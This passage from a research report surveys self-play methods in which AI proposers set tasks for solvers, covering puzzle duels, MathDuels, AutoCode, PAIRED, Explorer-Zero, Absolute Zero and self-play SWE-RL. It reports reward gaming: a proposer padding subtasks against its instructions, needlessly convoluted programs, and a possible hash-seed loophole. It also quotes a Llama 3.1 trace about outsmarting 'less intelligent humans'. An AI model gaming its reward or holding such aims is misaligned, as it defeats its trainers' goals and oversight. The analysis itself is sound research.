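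Whether such puzzles test reasoning depends on what a solver can do besides guess. One of GPT-5.2 Pro's winning puzzles hid a 12-character password. The function scrambles each character's numerical code with that of the character before it, compares the results with 12 stored numbers, and then imposes 13 more conditions. The puzzle looks hard, but a solver can deduce two characters from one condition, which amounts to requiring that 256 times the first character's code plus the last character's code equal 19,233. All the codes are below 256, so the first must be 75 ("K") and the last must be 33 ("!").

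The scrambling treats the last character as the one before the first, which gives a solver a starting point. From "K" and the second stored number, a solver can calculate that the next character is "3". From "3" and the third number, it gets "y", and so on to "K3ySt0n3_42!". Claude Opus 4.5 failed this puzzle with an answer that began with "K3" and ended with "!", which suggests that it had worked out part of the solution and then gone wrong. This puzzle does test reasoning, and it also requires a dozen steps of exact arithmetic.

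With a true SHA-256 code, a solver can only guess the answer or remember it. GPT-5.5 disguised the first block of the Bitcoin ledger as a puzzle that would take up to 2³² (about 4.3 billion) guesses. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the block and gave the answer, 2,083,236,893, from memory. Henniger and Poesia consider such puzzles a poor strategy, since other models may well have memorised the same constants.

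GPT-5.5 also combined the two kinds of difficulty. It hid a text in the exponents of an enormous number's prime factors, so that 2⁹⁹ stood for the letter with code 99, 3¹¹⁰ for the letter with code 110, and so on. It then shifted each letter by 13 places in the alphabet and checked the result with a cryptographic function. Claude Sonnet 4.6 undid the first two layers, which takes reasoning. No model reversed the cryptographic function, but Sonnet got past it by recognising a published test example whose password is "password" written three times.

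The miniature RSA puzzle is hard mainly because the solver can't run code. With code, it could try all 1,022,117 possibilities in about a second.

### Mathematics problems that models write for each other

Ordinary mathematics problems make this kind of hiding harder. In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 19 entrants set each other problems in six areas, from algebra to probability. Some entrants were the same model given different amounts of time to think. Each entrant wrote 30 problems and attempted every other entrant's.

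The proposer writes a problem in three stages. It first writes itself a prompt on how to create a hard problem in a given area. It then follows that prompt to write a problem whose answer is a single number or formula. Finally, it rewrites the problem to require deeper reasoning.

To measure what each stage adds, Xu and colleagues took the four strongest proposers and stopped the process at different points. They recorded 432 attempts by solvers for each version and counted the wrong answers:

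| How the proposer wrote the problem | Solver errors, no code | Solver errors, with code |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the topic | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| From its own prompt | 9.5% | 6.9% |
| From its own prompt, then rewritten to be harder | 25.0% | 21.1% |

These are the solvers' error rates, so the rise from 5.1% to 25.0% means the problems became harder, provided that the reference answers were right. Letting solvers run code removed only a small part of the added difficulty, unlike in the RSA puzzle. Letting proposers run code also made little difference. A proposer can therefore write much harder problems by planning and revising, without new knowledge or training. Even so, the solvers answered about three-quarters of the hardest set correctly, and in the main contest every solver got about 39% of the valid problems right.

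The contest has no program that can check an answer against the problem, so GPT-5.4 acts as a verifier if at least one solver disagrees with the proposer's answer. It reads the problem, the proposer's answer, and the solvers' answers and reasoning. It decides whether the problem has a single well-defined answer, then picks the correct one from the candidates. If its choice differs from the proposer's answer, its choice replaces it. It threw out 11 of the 570 problems, leaving 559.

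Checking a problem with a model is less reliable than running a program. GPT-5.4 was also one of the contestants, so Xu and colleagues repeated its checks on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models agreed on whether to keep a problem 97.5% of the time. They disagreed on about ten problems, which is a lot given that GPT-5.4 had rejected only 11 in the whole contest, so they may have differed considerably on which problems were flawed. On the problems that both kept, they chose the same answer 99.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues checked the two exceptions by hand and found that each model had been wrong once.

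The method is least reliable for the hardest problems. The verifier can only choose from the answers it receives, so it can't choose the right one if the proposer and all the solvers are wrong. If they all make the same mistake, their answers match and the problem never reaches the verifier.

### Rating problems and solvers on one scale

Xu and colleagues turn the results into ratings with the Rasch model, which comes from the theory of educational testing. It gives each solver an ability s and each problem a difficulty d, and assumes that the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

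P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d)).

If s equals d, the chance is 50%. If s is greater by 1, it is about 73%, and if by 2, about 88%. Xu and colleagues find the abilities and difficulties that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. A problem that nobody solved would get an infinite difficulty, because a larger d always fits better, so they add a small penalty for extreme values. They then convert the results to a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which a solver rated 400 points above a problem has ten-to-one odds of solving it.

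A proposer's rating is the average difficulty of its problems. A problem the proposer itself got wrong can't count as harder than the average of those it got right, so a proposer can't raise its rating by writing hard problems with wrong answers.

Solving and writing were partly separate abilities. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems, which other models solved only 62.9% of the time. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh of 19 as a solver and last as a proposer. Gemini 3 Flash, with little time to think, ranked last as a solver and eighth as a proposer. Over all 19 entrants, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.59, compared with 0.81 in the programming duels. One likely reason for the lower correlation is that the verifier here can correct a proposer's wrong answer and keep the problem, while in the duels a proposer with a wrong answer loses the round.

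Weaker proposers tended to write textbook exercises, while stronger ones wrote problems whose structure the solver had to discover before it could use a standard method. The most technical problems were not always the hardest. For example, 17 models solved a question GPT-5.2 wrote in advanced topology, but only 11 solved its two-sentence question about colouring the corners of a 12-sided polygon.

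None of this shows that a problem is too hard for its proposer to solve. The proposer never attempts the problem without prior knowledge of it, and the problem's Rasch difficulty is based entirely on other models' results. A problem can have a high rating because the proposer is stronger than most of the opponents, as in the duels that proposers won with puzzles they could solve.

The closest evidence comes from valid problems that the proposer answered wrongly. Kimi K2.5 asked how many subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. This is the same as arranging the numbers in a circle, like the hours on a clock, and choosing only numbers at least three places apart. The correct answer is 98, made up of the empty subset, 12 subsets with one number, 42 with two, 40 with three and 3 with four. Kimi K2.5 answered 199, although 16 of the 19 entrants got it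 right. DeepSeek-V3.2 also gave a wrong answer to its own question in functional analysis, which 15 of 17 models solved. A proposer can therefore fail its own problem even when most other models find it easy.

### Programming problems that the proposer could not solve

In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in competitive programming, where programs must be both correct and fast. Their proposer starts from an existing problem on Codeforces, a contest site, and adds, removes or changes some of its conditions. It then writes two solutions to the new problem. The reference solution is meant to be fast enough for the contest. The brute-force solution tries every possibility, so it is slow but much less likely to be wrong.

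The system runs both programs on many test inputs, including an exhaustive set of small ones. Other programs written by the model reject inputs that break the rules of the problem and compare the outputs. The problem passes only if the two solutions agree on every test, though the brute-force one may time out on large inputs. For example, a program that can find the shortest route through 500 towns can be checked on six towns against one that tries every route. Agreement on small inputs is good evidence that the fast method is right, but it can't rule out a mistake that appears only on large ones.

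This check discarded 27% of the problems and raised the share with a correct reference solution from 86% to 94%. Out of every 100 problems, it removed about ten of the 14 with wrong reference solutions, but also about 17 with correct ones, presumably because the brute-force program or the tests were wrong.

Zhou and colleagues report that about 4.2% of the problems were solvable but beyond the model that wrote them, meaning that the problem made sense but the model's reference solution was wrong. This is a looser test than having the model repeatedly attempt the problem from scratch, because it relies on one program that the model wrote while creating the problem. The model may also have been able to solve small cases by brute force, but it lacked a correct method fast enough for large ones. Training might teach that kind of skill.

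The automatic check cannot pick out these problems, because when the two programs disagree, it rejects the problem without determining whether the question or the reference solution is at fault. Human experts had to find the good ones by hand, which Zhou and colleagues describe as extremely laborious. A brute-force program known to be correct could still grade a solver's answers on small inputs, so some of these problems might be usable without a correct reference solution.

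Their published example shows how much care this takes. Two chains want to open as many restaurants as possible between them, with at least one each, in a town whose junctions form a tree. Restaurants at neighbouring junctions must belong to the same chain, and restaurants two roads apart must belong to different chains. For five junctions in a row, the model's sample output gives a maximum of three restaurants. But one chain can take the first two junctions and the other the last two, which makes four and breaks no rule. The question is well-posed, but its worked example would mislead anyone who relied on it.

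Expert competitive programmers also judged 61.6% of the problems good enough to train a language model (over 80% of those that had passed the automatic check) and 3.2% good enough for top international contests. About 23% of the problems that passed had something new in their design, though most of them combined familiar techniques. On average, the new problems were 334 points harder on the Codeforces scale than the ones they came from. Only about 5% were at the right level for the model's own training, meaning that it solved them between 10% and 50% of the time. Wolf and colleagues found much the same for code tasks.

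Models were poor judges of which problems were good. The experts' quality ratings correlated with each other at 0.71, and those of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, correlated at 0.72, but the correlation between o3's ratings and the experts' was only 0.07. A second model's approval would therefore do little to keep a proposer from writing pointless tasks. Difficulty was a better guide to quality. The experts' difficulty ratings correlated with their quality ratings at up to 0.60, though the models' predictions of difficulty did so at only about 0.18.

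## Simulated agents and robots: tasks that someone must first complete

A proposer that has to write down an answer can get it wrong, as happened more than a quarter of the time in the programming duels. In a simulated world, the proposer can instead act until it reaches some state, and "reach this state" is then a task with a known solution. Unlike the puzzle contests, these experiments also train the agents over many rounds. However, their worlds are small: mazes, a table with blocks on it, and a handful of imitation phone apps.

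### PowerPlay: no new task without a solver for it

An early and very strict version of the idea comes from Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*. The system searches for pairs, each made up of a new task and a modified version of the current solver. It accepts a pair only after showing that:

- the current solver cannot do the new task,
- the modified solver can do it, and
- the modified solver can still do every task accepted earlier.

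The modified solver then replaces the current one, and the search starts again. The search tries pairs roughly in order of how little computation they take to find and check, so it tends to find the simplest task that the current solver can't do. It accepts a task only if the new solver can do it and the old one can't, so an impossible task never gets onto the list.

These rules do less to prevent pointless tasks. At the start, even copying an input to the output counts as a new skill. A solver with plenty of storage could go on adding a separate piece of code for each trivial task for a long time. Schmidhuber expects this to stop by the time storage runs out, because the solver must then reuse the same code for several tasks. The search is also greedy, so a large supply of easy tasks can keep it from reaching hard ones, at least for a while.

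Schmidhuber also worried that, in a world that changes unpredictably, a modified solver might finish an old task faster just because conditions happened to be easier. The strict version of PowerPlay therefore replays the recorded inputs and requires the same actions as before. A looser version relies on repeated trials. Most of the later systems accept a task after a single success.

### Alice and Bob

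Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, divided the work between two agents. Alice, the proposer, and Bob, the solver, have the same design but separate weights, and they take turns controlling the same body. Alice starts in some state, acts for a while and then stops. Bob's task depends on the version of the game:

- In the repeat version, the simulator returns to the starting state, and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice stopped.
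- In the reverse version, Bob takes over where Alice stopped and has to get back to where she started.

Alice's path is a solution in the repeat version but may not be one in the reverse version, because some actions are hard to undo. In one test world, a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Rolling down is much easier than climbing up, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the repeat version there. Actions that are harder to undo than to do can be useful when a way to undo them certainly exists, as when a proposer plants a bug in working code and asks a solver to repair it.

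The rewards depend on time. If Alice takes t_A steps before stopping and Bob takes t_B steps to finish, then

Bob's reward = −γ t_B

Alice's reward = γ max(0, t_B − t_A),

where γ is a constant that sets the scale. If Bob fails, t_B counts as all the time that Alice left him, t_max − t_A.

Suppose the limit is 30 steps, γ is 1, and Bob fails. If Alice took 5 steps, Bob's time counts as 25 and she earns 20. If she took 10 steps, she earns 10, and if she took 15 or more, she earns nothing. Alice therefore does best by finding the shortest task that Bob cannot do, and any task that takes her at least half the time limit earns her nothing. Unlike the solve-rate reward, this one compares Bob's time with Alice's.

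Sukhbaatar and colleagues also worked out where the game should end up in an idealised world. This world has finitely many states and no randomness, games can start from any state, and Bob can learn a separate response for every combination of current state and goal. They assume either the repeat version or a world in which every move is perfectly reversible, and that neither agent can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

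Alice must then earn nothing. If she earned a reward on some task, Bob would be taking longer than she did, and he could do better by switching to the shortest route. Now suppose Bob takes a longer route than necessary between some pair of states. Alice cannot be setting that task, because Bob could then improve. But she could start setting it, take the shortest route herself and earn a reward, which contradicts the first step. So Bob must know the shortest route between every pair of states.

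At that point Alice has nothing left to teach Bob, and the size of the world has limited what he can learn. Real training may stop well before then. The argument assumes that each agent can switch directly to any better strategy, but neural networks change in small steps. If agents improve in small steps, the argument guarantees only that Bob becomes fast at the tasks Alice actually sets, and for neural networks it doesn't guarantee even that. When the agents controlled a simulated swimming worm, Alice came to prefer one direction and mostly taught Bob to swim that way.

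In most of the experiments, self-play helped Bob learn another task that he trained on at the same time. In a grid world with a light switch, a key switch and a door, Alice's tasks involved one object at first, then two, then three. In the strategy game StarCraft, where the goal was to produce soldiers, Bob learned faster with self-play and ended with a higher score than an agent rewarded for visiting unfamiliar states. On the swimming task, Bob learned sooner than agents trained with other exploration methods but ended at about the same level as one of them.

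The benefit depended on how closely Alice's tasks resembled the target task. In the grid world, the target task always began with the light off. When half the self-play games also began with the light off, the repeat version helped a lot. When only 30% did, the repeat version did poorly. The reverse version did well in that case, because Bob often had to turn the light back on. Bob can thus learn the wrong habits from tasks that are valid and suitably difficult.

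### A robot arm that sets its own goals

*Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) trained Bob only on Alice's goals. Both agents control a simulated robot arm at a table with objects on it. Alice moves the arm for a fixed number of steps, and the final arrangement of the objects becomes the goal. Bob starts from the original arrangement in his own copy of the world. A game continues for up to five goals but ends early if Alice moves no objects or knocks one off the table.

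Alice earns 5 points if Bob fails and none if he succeeds, plus 1 for any valid goal. She loses 3 if an object ends up outside the permitted area. The reward doesn't depend on how long she takes, so unlike the reward in the 2017 version, it gives her no reason to prefer the easier of two goals that Bob fails.

When Bob fails, the system also trains him to imitate Alice's actions, which demonstrate how to reach the goal. It ignores her actions when he succeeds, because she may have reached the goal by accident and by a poor route.

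Plappert and colleagues tested Bob on four tasks that they had designed by hand and never used in its training. The tasks were to push one or two blocks into place, flip them to show the right faces, lift one to a point in the air, or stack them. Bob learned all four skills, whereas an agent trained directly on a mixture of the same tasks learned none. Such an agent never learned to lift or stack blocks even with a hand-made curriculum that the researchers had spent considerable time improving.

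They then trained Bob with up to ten objects of varied shapes and tested him on tasks such as setting a table and arranging dominoes, with 100 trials of each. He did reasonably well on many of these, including some with unfamiliar objects. He did less well at catching a rolling ball, building a rainbow from curved pieces and stacking more than three blocks in a given order.

Bob failed every held-out task when imitation was removed from his training. When he imitated all of Alice's paths, including those for goals he had already reached, his progress on flipping was unstable. With one goal per game instead of five, he learned more slowly and less steadily.

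So knowing that a goal was reachable was not enough for Bob to learn to reach it. A solve-rate filter would have discarded the goals he always failed, but Bob could learn from them because he also had Alice's path to each one. Few of the language-model systems in this report use the proposer's solution this way. They usually hide it from the solver and use it only to check answers.

### What a demonstration guarantees

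Any goal Alice sets is within her own abilities, because she has just reached it, but it can easily be beyond Bob's. His weights are different, and his task is harder because he must reach one particular state, while Alice may stop anywhere. In the two-block world, later versions of Alice set goals that were harder for Bob than those set by earlier versions. She learned to lift several blocks at once and to build a tower that she kept upright with a joint of the arm. Bob eventually learned such techniques by imitation.

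Alice may not be able to reach her own goals on demand. Similarly, someone who gives a Rubik's cube twenty random turns has set a hard task without knowing how to solve it. With a list of the turns, she could undo them one at a time, but without it she would need the same skill as anyone else. The scrambled cube is a planted task beyond its proposer's ability, and it is useful because people can learn general methods for solving it.

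Plappert and colleagues' Alice could not be tested on whether it can reach its own goals again when given them, because its network has no input for a goal. Alice probably reached some of its goals by luck, which is why the researchers filtered its demonstrations.

Alice rarely reaches hard goals by luck, though. Suppose she accidentally stacks two blocks once in a thousand turns, so Bob sees that goal just as rarely. If he fails, Alice's reward makes her more likely to repeat the actions that produced the stack, and after enough repetitions she can stack blocks regularly. Difficult goals therefore become common mainly as Alice learns to reach them, and by then they are no longer beyond her ability.

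An unlikely goal also need not be difficult. If Alice sweeps the arm across the table, she will probably never produce the same arrangement of blocks again, but Bob can reproduce it if he knows how to push a block to a chosen spot.

The loop can therefore run out of tasks once Alice stops finding new states. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation*, Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues (2024) treat this as the natural end of training, when Alice proposes nothing new and Bob solves everything she proposes. They then reuse Bob's skills for tasks he has not seen, such as moving a cube past a wall. On most of these tasks, his skills worked better than those learned by other unsupervised methods, and they also worked on a real robot arm. Training had to take place in simulation because Bob must start from exactly the same state as Alice, and on a real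 table even repeating a successful push might fail.

### PAIRED: a second solver shows that the task can be done

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), the proposer builds the world itself, whereas Alice sets goals in a world that already exists. It places a starting point, a goal and up to 50 wall blocks on a 13-by-13 grid. Because it can only place objects and can't move through the maze, every maze is, in a trivial sense, too hard for it to solve. Another agent has to show that the goal can be reached.

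The obvious reward for such a proposer is the negative of the solver's score. Under this purely adversarial reward, walling in the goal is an optimal strategy, because the solver then scores zero whatever it learns. A hard but solvable maze gives the proposer the same reward only until the solver begins to succeed.

Dennis and colleagues avoid this with a method called PAIRED, which adds a second solver. The protagonist is the solver they want to train, and the antagonist is on the proposer's side. The proposer's reward is the regret:

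regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return.

A solver's return is 1 − 0.9 × M/T if it reaches the goal after M of the T steps allowed, and 0 if it fails. Both solvers make several attempts at each maze. The antagonist's best return and the protagonist's average go into the formula. With T = 250, five invented mazes would give these results:

| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's average return | Regret | Purely adversarial reward |
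|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: both always arrive in 10 steps | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0 | −0.964 |
| Learnable, short: antagonist needs 25 steps, protagonist arrives once in five attempts, in 50 steps | 0.910 | 0.164 | 0.746 | −0.164 |
| Learnable, long: antagonist needs 100 steps, protagonist always fails | 0.640 | 0 | 0.640 | 0 |
| Possible, but both always fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

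The adversarial proposer gets more reward for the impossible maze than for the short learnable one, because the protagonist sometimes solves the short one. When the reward is regret, the proposer gets nothing for the impossible maze and a positive reward for either learnable maze. Regret also favours the easiest maze that the protagonist fails. If the protagonist failed every attempt at the short maze, the regret would rise to 0.910, compared with 0.640 for the long one.

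In the experiments, only PAIRED kept producing mazes that took longer to walk through but could still be solved. Dennis and colleagues then tested the trained solvers on mazes designed by people, with 50 trials per method on each. The PAIRED solver did clearly better than the others on two of these, Labyrinth and Maze, but still failed most trials. In Labyrinth, it reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for a solver trained against an adversarial proposer and none for one trained on random mazes. In Maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%.

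In a second experiment, a proposer could push against the joints of a simulated one-legged robot. The researchers gradually raised the limit on the pushes over the first 300 rounds. Once the adversarial proposer reached full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training. The PAIRED proposer, whose limit rose on the same schedule, kept the task possible even at full strength.

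### Where the regret estimate fails

True regret compares the protagonist with the best possible solver. Dennis and colleagues prove that if PAIRED's agents reach an equilibrium in which the proposer and antagonist coordinate perfectly, the protagonist minimizes its largest regret. At that equilibrium, the protagonist will also succeed in every possible maze, provided that some single strategy can do so and success is clearly separate from failure. In practice, though, the proposer can compare the protagonist only with an antagonist that is still learning.

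As the fourth row of the table shows, a maze that is possible but too hard for both solvers earns no more than an impossible one. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that both solvers will fail hard settings at first, so the antagonist then has no signal to learn from. Dennis and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried a different way of building mazes, probably because its early random mazes were more often impossible. The longest routes the solvers learned fell from about 15 steps to about 2 on average.

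The antagonist can also stop improving later, and *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) notes that the proposer then can't go on training the protagonist. Dennis and colleagues tried to prevent this by using the best member of a group of solvers as the antagonist, but the results were worse. In PAIRED, the proposer doesn't have to solve its own tasks, but training is limited by the antagonist's ability instead.

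The proposer can also be rewarded for mazes whose outcome depends on luck. Suppose a maze has a fork with no clue to the correct branch, and a wrong turn leaves no time to go back. The correct branch gives a return of 0.9 and the wrong one gives 0. If two equally good solvers each guess four times, the antagonist's best return averages 0.84 and the protagonist's average return is 0.45. The proposer's reward is the difference, about 0.39, and neither solver can learn anything that would reduce it.

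On some levels, the solver has regret that no training can remove, and this is a problem even when regret is estimated exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that the proposer may keep returning to these levels after the solver has done as well as it can on them. Learning then stalls, although the solver could still improve on other levels. The paper's modified method continued to learn in experiments where the ordinary method stalled.

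The proposer can also raise regret by helping the antagonist in ways that teach the protagonist nothing useful. For example, it might put the goal where the antagonist tends to look first.

One remedy is to train a new solver in each environment the proposer suggests until it stops improving, but this takes a lot of computation. *TRACED* (2025) uses an estimate that takes less, based on the solver's error in predicting its own reward, and adds its error in predicting what would happen next.

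### Explorer-Zero: demonstrated tasks for language agents

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) applies Alice's method to language models that act in three text-based worlds. ALFWorld simulates a household, ScienceWorld simulates simple science experiments, and AppWorld simulates apps for things like music and to-do lists. The proposer and solver start from the same model but train separately, in alternating phases.

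The proposer first explores for a number of turns, announces a task, and tries to do it. It can record subtasks along the way, and the system saves the state of the world each time. When the proposer finishes, it writes the final task description, and the system saves the final state as the reference answer. The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only the description. A program then compares the changes that the proposer and solver made to the world, so no model has to judge the result.

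In one early ALFWorld game, the proposer picked up a spoon and tried to put it in a cabinet, but nothing happened. It then put the spoon in a drawer and submitted the task "Put a spoon in the drawer." It didn't need to know beforehand what would work, because it wrote the final task description after acting. In a later game, it took a plate from a cabinet, cooled it in the fridge and put it back, which made a two-part task.

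The proposer's difficulty reward peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. The proposer also earns 0.3 for each recorded subtask and 0.3 for each different type of action it used. The solver earns 1 if it reaches the final state, and otherwise earns the fraction of subtasks it completed. This partial credit lets the solver learn from a group of attempts that all fail, as long as some get further than others.

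Liu and colleagues compared the trained solvers by the benchmarks' own tests. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, for a model with 4 billion parameters in the first two worlds and one with 30 billion in AppWorld:

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero: the solver's most common final state serves as the answer | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
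| Self-Challenging: an untrained proposer writes tasks and test programs | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

In AppWorld, Explorer-Zero did nearly as well as training on human-written tasks, and using it before that training improved the results in all three worlds. To test what the demonstrations contributed, Liu and colleagues also tried a proposer that wrote tasks without exploring, with the solver's most common final state as the answer. In ScienceWorld, the solver then reached only 4.8%, below the untrained model. It reached 24.7% with demonstrated tasks but no subtasks, and 42.9% with subtasks. The 4.8% and 24.7% runs differed in both the tasks and how they were checked, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

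The proposer could raise its reward by adding pointless subtasks, since three subtasks add 0.9, almost as much as a perfect difficulty score. In one AppWorld game, it recorded logging in to the music app as a subtask, against its instructions, and the filter accepted it. Such padding does not seem to have become dominant, since a larger share of the proposer's actions contributed to the final task than for a proposer that got no reward for subtasks. But the tasks did become narrower during training, as the share involving more than one app fell from 27% to 18%.

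Describing tasks in words also weakens the guarantee a demonstration provides. For the robot arm, the goal is the final state itself. In Explorer-Zero, the proposer describes that state in a sentence. If it leaves something out, a solver that does exactly as asked can still fail the check. The filter makes sure that every app or object in the description appeared in the demonstration, but not that the description covers every change that matters. By Liu and colleagues' measure, the share of well-posed tasks in AppWorld rose from 56% to 77% during training, so about a quarter were still faulty at the end.

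The proposer has an advantage over the solver largely because it chooses the task after seeing what worked. Giving the proposer its own task descriptions later, without its notes, would show how many of the tasks it could do on demand.

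## Language-model training in which running a program supplies the answer

When a language model gets its reference answers by running programs, those answers are rarely wrong, even for tasks the model could not have solved itself. But running a program does not show whether the task is useful for training.

### Absolute Zero: three tasks from one program

In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues train one model on tasks with three parts: a Python program, an input, and the output the program returns. Each task type hides a different part from the solver.

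| Task | Proposer supplies | Python computes | Solver sees | Solver must find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A program and an input | The output | The program and the input | The output |
| Abduction | A program and an input | The output | The program and the output | An input that gives this output |
| Induction | Ten inputs and a message about an existing program | Ten outputs | Five inputs with their outputs, and the message | A program that also works on the other five inputs |

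Training starts from a single program that returns its input unchanged. After that, each time the proposer writes a task, its prompt includes six of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

One of the published programs takes a list of numbers, replaces 0 with 2, 1 with 3, 2 with 1, and 3 with 0, leaves 4 unchanged, and adds up the results. Zhao and colleagues present it as an induction task, but the program would work for all three task types.

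In a deduction task, the proposer might supply the list 3, 0, 2, 4. Python computes 0 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 7, and the solver has to get the same number by tracing the program.

For abduction, the solver would see the program and the output 7. The proposer's list is a correct answer, but so are [4, 1] and a list of seven 2s. Python runs the program on whatever the solver submits, so any of these lists earns the reward.

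For induction, the proposer wrote ten lists. The solver sees the first five:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| 4, 1 | 7 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 6 |
| 3, 0, 2, 4 | 7 |

The proposer's message reveals only that the program turns a list of whole numbers into one number. A solver that guesses the right kind of rule can find the rest by algebra. The first line shows that 0 becomes 2. The fourth line then shows that the replacements of 1 and 2 add up to 4, so 3 must become 0 in the second line. The third line shows that the replacements of 4 and 1 add up to 7, and the fifth shows that those of 4 and 2 add up to 5. The replacement of 1 is therefore 2 more than that of 2, so 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1, and 4 stays 4. Python then tests the solver's program on the hidden lists, such as 1, 1, 1, which should give 9.

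The proposer gets the answer to each type of task without having to solve it. In deduction, Python runs the program and supplies the output. In abduction, the proposer plants the answer by choosing the input first. In induction, the proposer starts with the program that the solver has to reconstruct.

### What the validity tests let through

A proposed program must run without error and return the same output twice, as in Pu and colleagues' data gate. It must also avoid a list of forbidden modules, which includes those for random numbers and dates and two that compute cryptographic hashes. A proposal that fails any of these checks earns −1. Zhao and colleagues describe the ban as a safety measure, but it also blocks the easiest way to write the hash puzzles that strong models tended to propose in the programming duels. A proposer could still write out a hash function in full.

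Nothing checks the message in an induction task, so it can give a misleading description alongside correct outputs. Five examples also fit many different rules, so a solver that finds a sensible one may still fail on the hidden inputs.

The test for repeatable output can miss programs whose output changes between sessions. Python's built-in `hash` function gives a different number for the same text each time Python starts, but the test calls the program twice within one session, so the numbers match. Unless the system fixes Python's hash seed, a program could pass by returning the remainder when a word's hash is divided by 4. The solver could only guess among the four possible remainders. If it guessed evenly, the proposer would earn an average of 0.65, close to the highest average that the difficulty reward allows, even though the task teaches nothing. The reward would therefore favour such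 a program, though Zhao and colleagues do not report any.

### What the models gained

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three sets of programming problems and six of mathematics problems, all written by people. The overall score is the average of the programming and mathematics averages:

| Starting model | Score before | Score after | Gain in programming | Gain in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
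| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 39.8 | 46.8 | 3.2 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 3.6 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Among the Coder models, larger ones gained more. The 7-billion-parameter Coder model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. The gains in mathematics are striking because all the training tasks were about code.

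The Qwen team's own instruction-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 46.7, almost the same as self-play reached from the same starting point. Self-play did this without the million or so examples that the Qwen team used, which is impressive, but the results do not show that the models moved beyond what ordinary training can achieve.

Most of the gain did not depend on training the proposer. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model only for solving, it scored 45.4, keeping 5.6 of the 7.0 points gained. The missing 1.4 points are equivalent to about five correct answers on AIME, a 30-question mathematics contest in the test set. Task variety made more difference. The score fell to 43.8 without earlier tasks in the proposer's prompt, and to 43.3 with deduction tasks alone.

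### Harder programs or more convoluted ones

The proposer's programs became more complex during training by two standard measures. They also differed more from earlier programs, and their outputs became more varied. The reward does not include any of these qualities, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that the proposer learned to write increasingly challenging tasks.

However, some of the complexity was unnecessary. In induction tasks, the solver writes its own program to do the same job as the proposer's. On one of the complexity measures, the proposer's version scored 0.27 higher on average, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as a tendency to make code look more convoluted. The difference is small, and it doesn't show how much of the increase in complexity over training was unnecessary.

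One published abduction task is an example of such padding. The program uses only the length of its input list, never the values, and its final transformation leaves everything unchanged. Yet its comments describe rebuilding a jumbled list as a matrix, following a "hill-climbing" pattern and then applying a complicated transformation. Any list of 20 items gives the required output, so a solver only has to work out the number 20, which is much simpler than the task the comments describe.

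Zhao and colleagues also tried to increase difficulty by asking the proposer to build new programs out of old ones. Often the new program just called an old one and returned its result. This met the requirement without adding difficulty, and the method did not noticeably improve training.

When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, they saw several passages of reasoning that worried them, and they published one from step 132. While planning a task, the model proposed an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function and wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and argue that such training needs oversight.

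The prompt asks for a program whose output is hard to predict, for use as an IQ test, and much of the passage exaggerates that request. The remark about less intelligent humans goes beyond it. A single passage isn't enough to establish whether self-play caused the remark or whether it reflects a lasting goal. The model does equate a hard task with a convoluted one in this passage.

### Self-play SWE-RL: breaking software that works

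In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) have a proposer plant bugs in real software projects and a solver, which is the same model with a different prompt, repair them. They use real projects because, they argue, someone who practised only with a Python interpreter could learn every quirk of the language but not what real software contains.

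1. The proposer explores a project, finds out how to run its tests, and selects some that pass.
2. It deletes or changes code so that some of those tests fail.
3. It removes or weakens tests to hide the bug.
4. The system erases the project's history, so that the solver can't look up the original code.
5. The solver receives the broken project and the test changes in reverse, which show what the repaired code must do. It gets no description of the bug in words.
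6. The system puts the original test files back and runs them on the repaired code. The solver earns 1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

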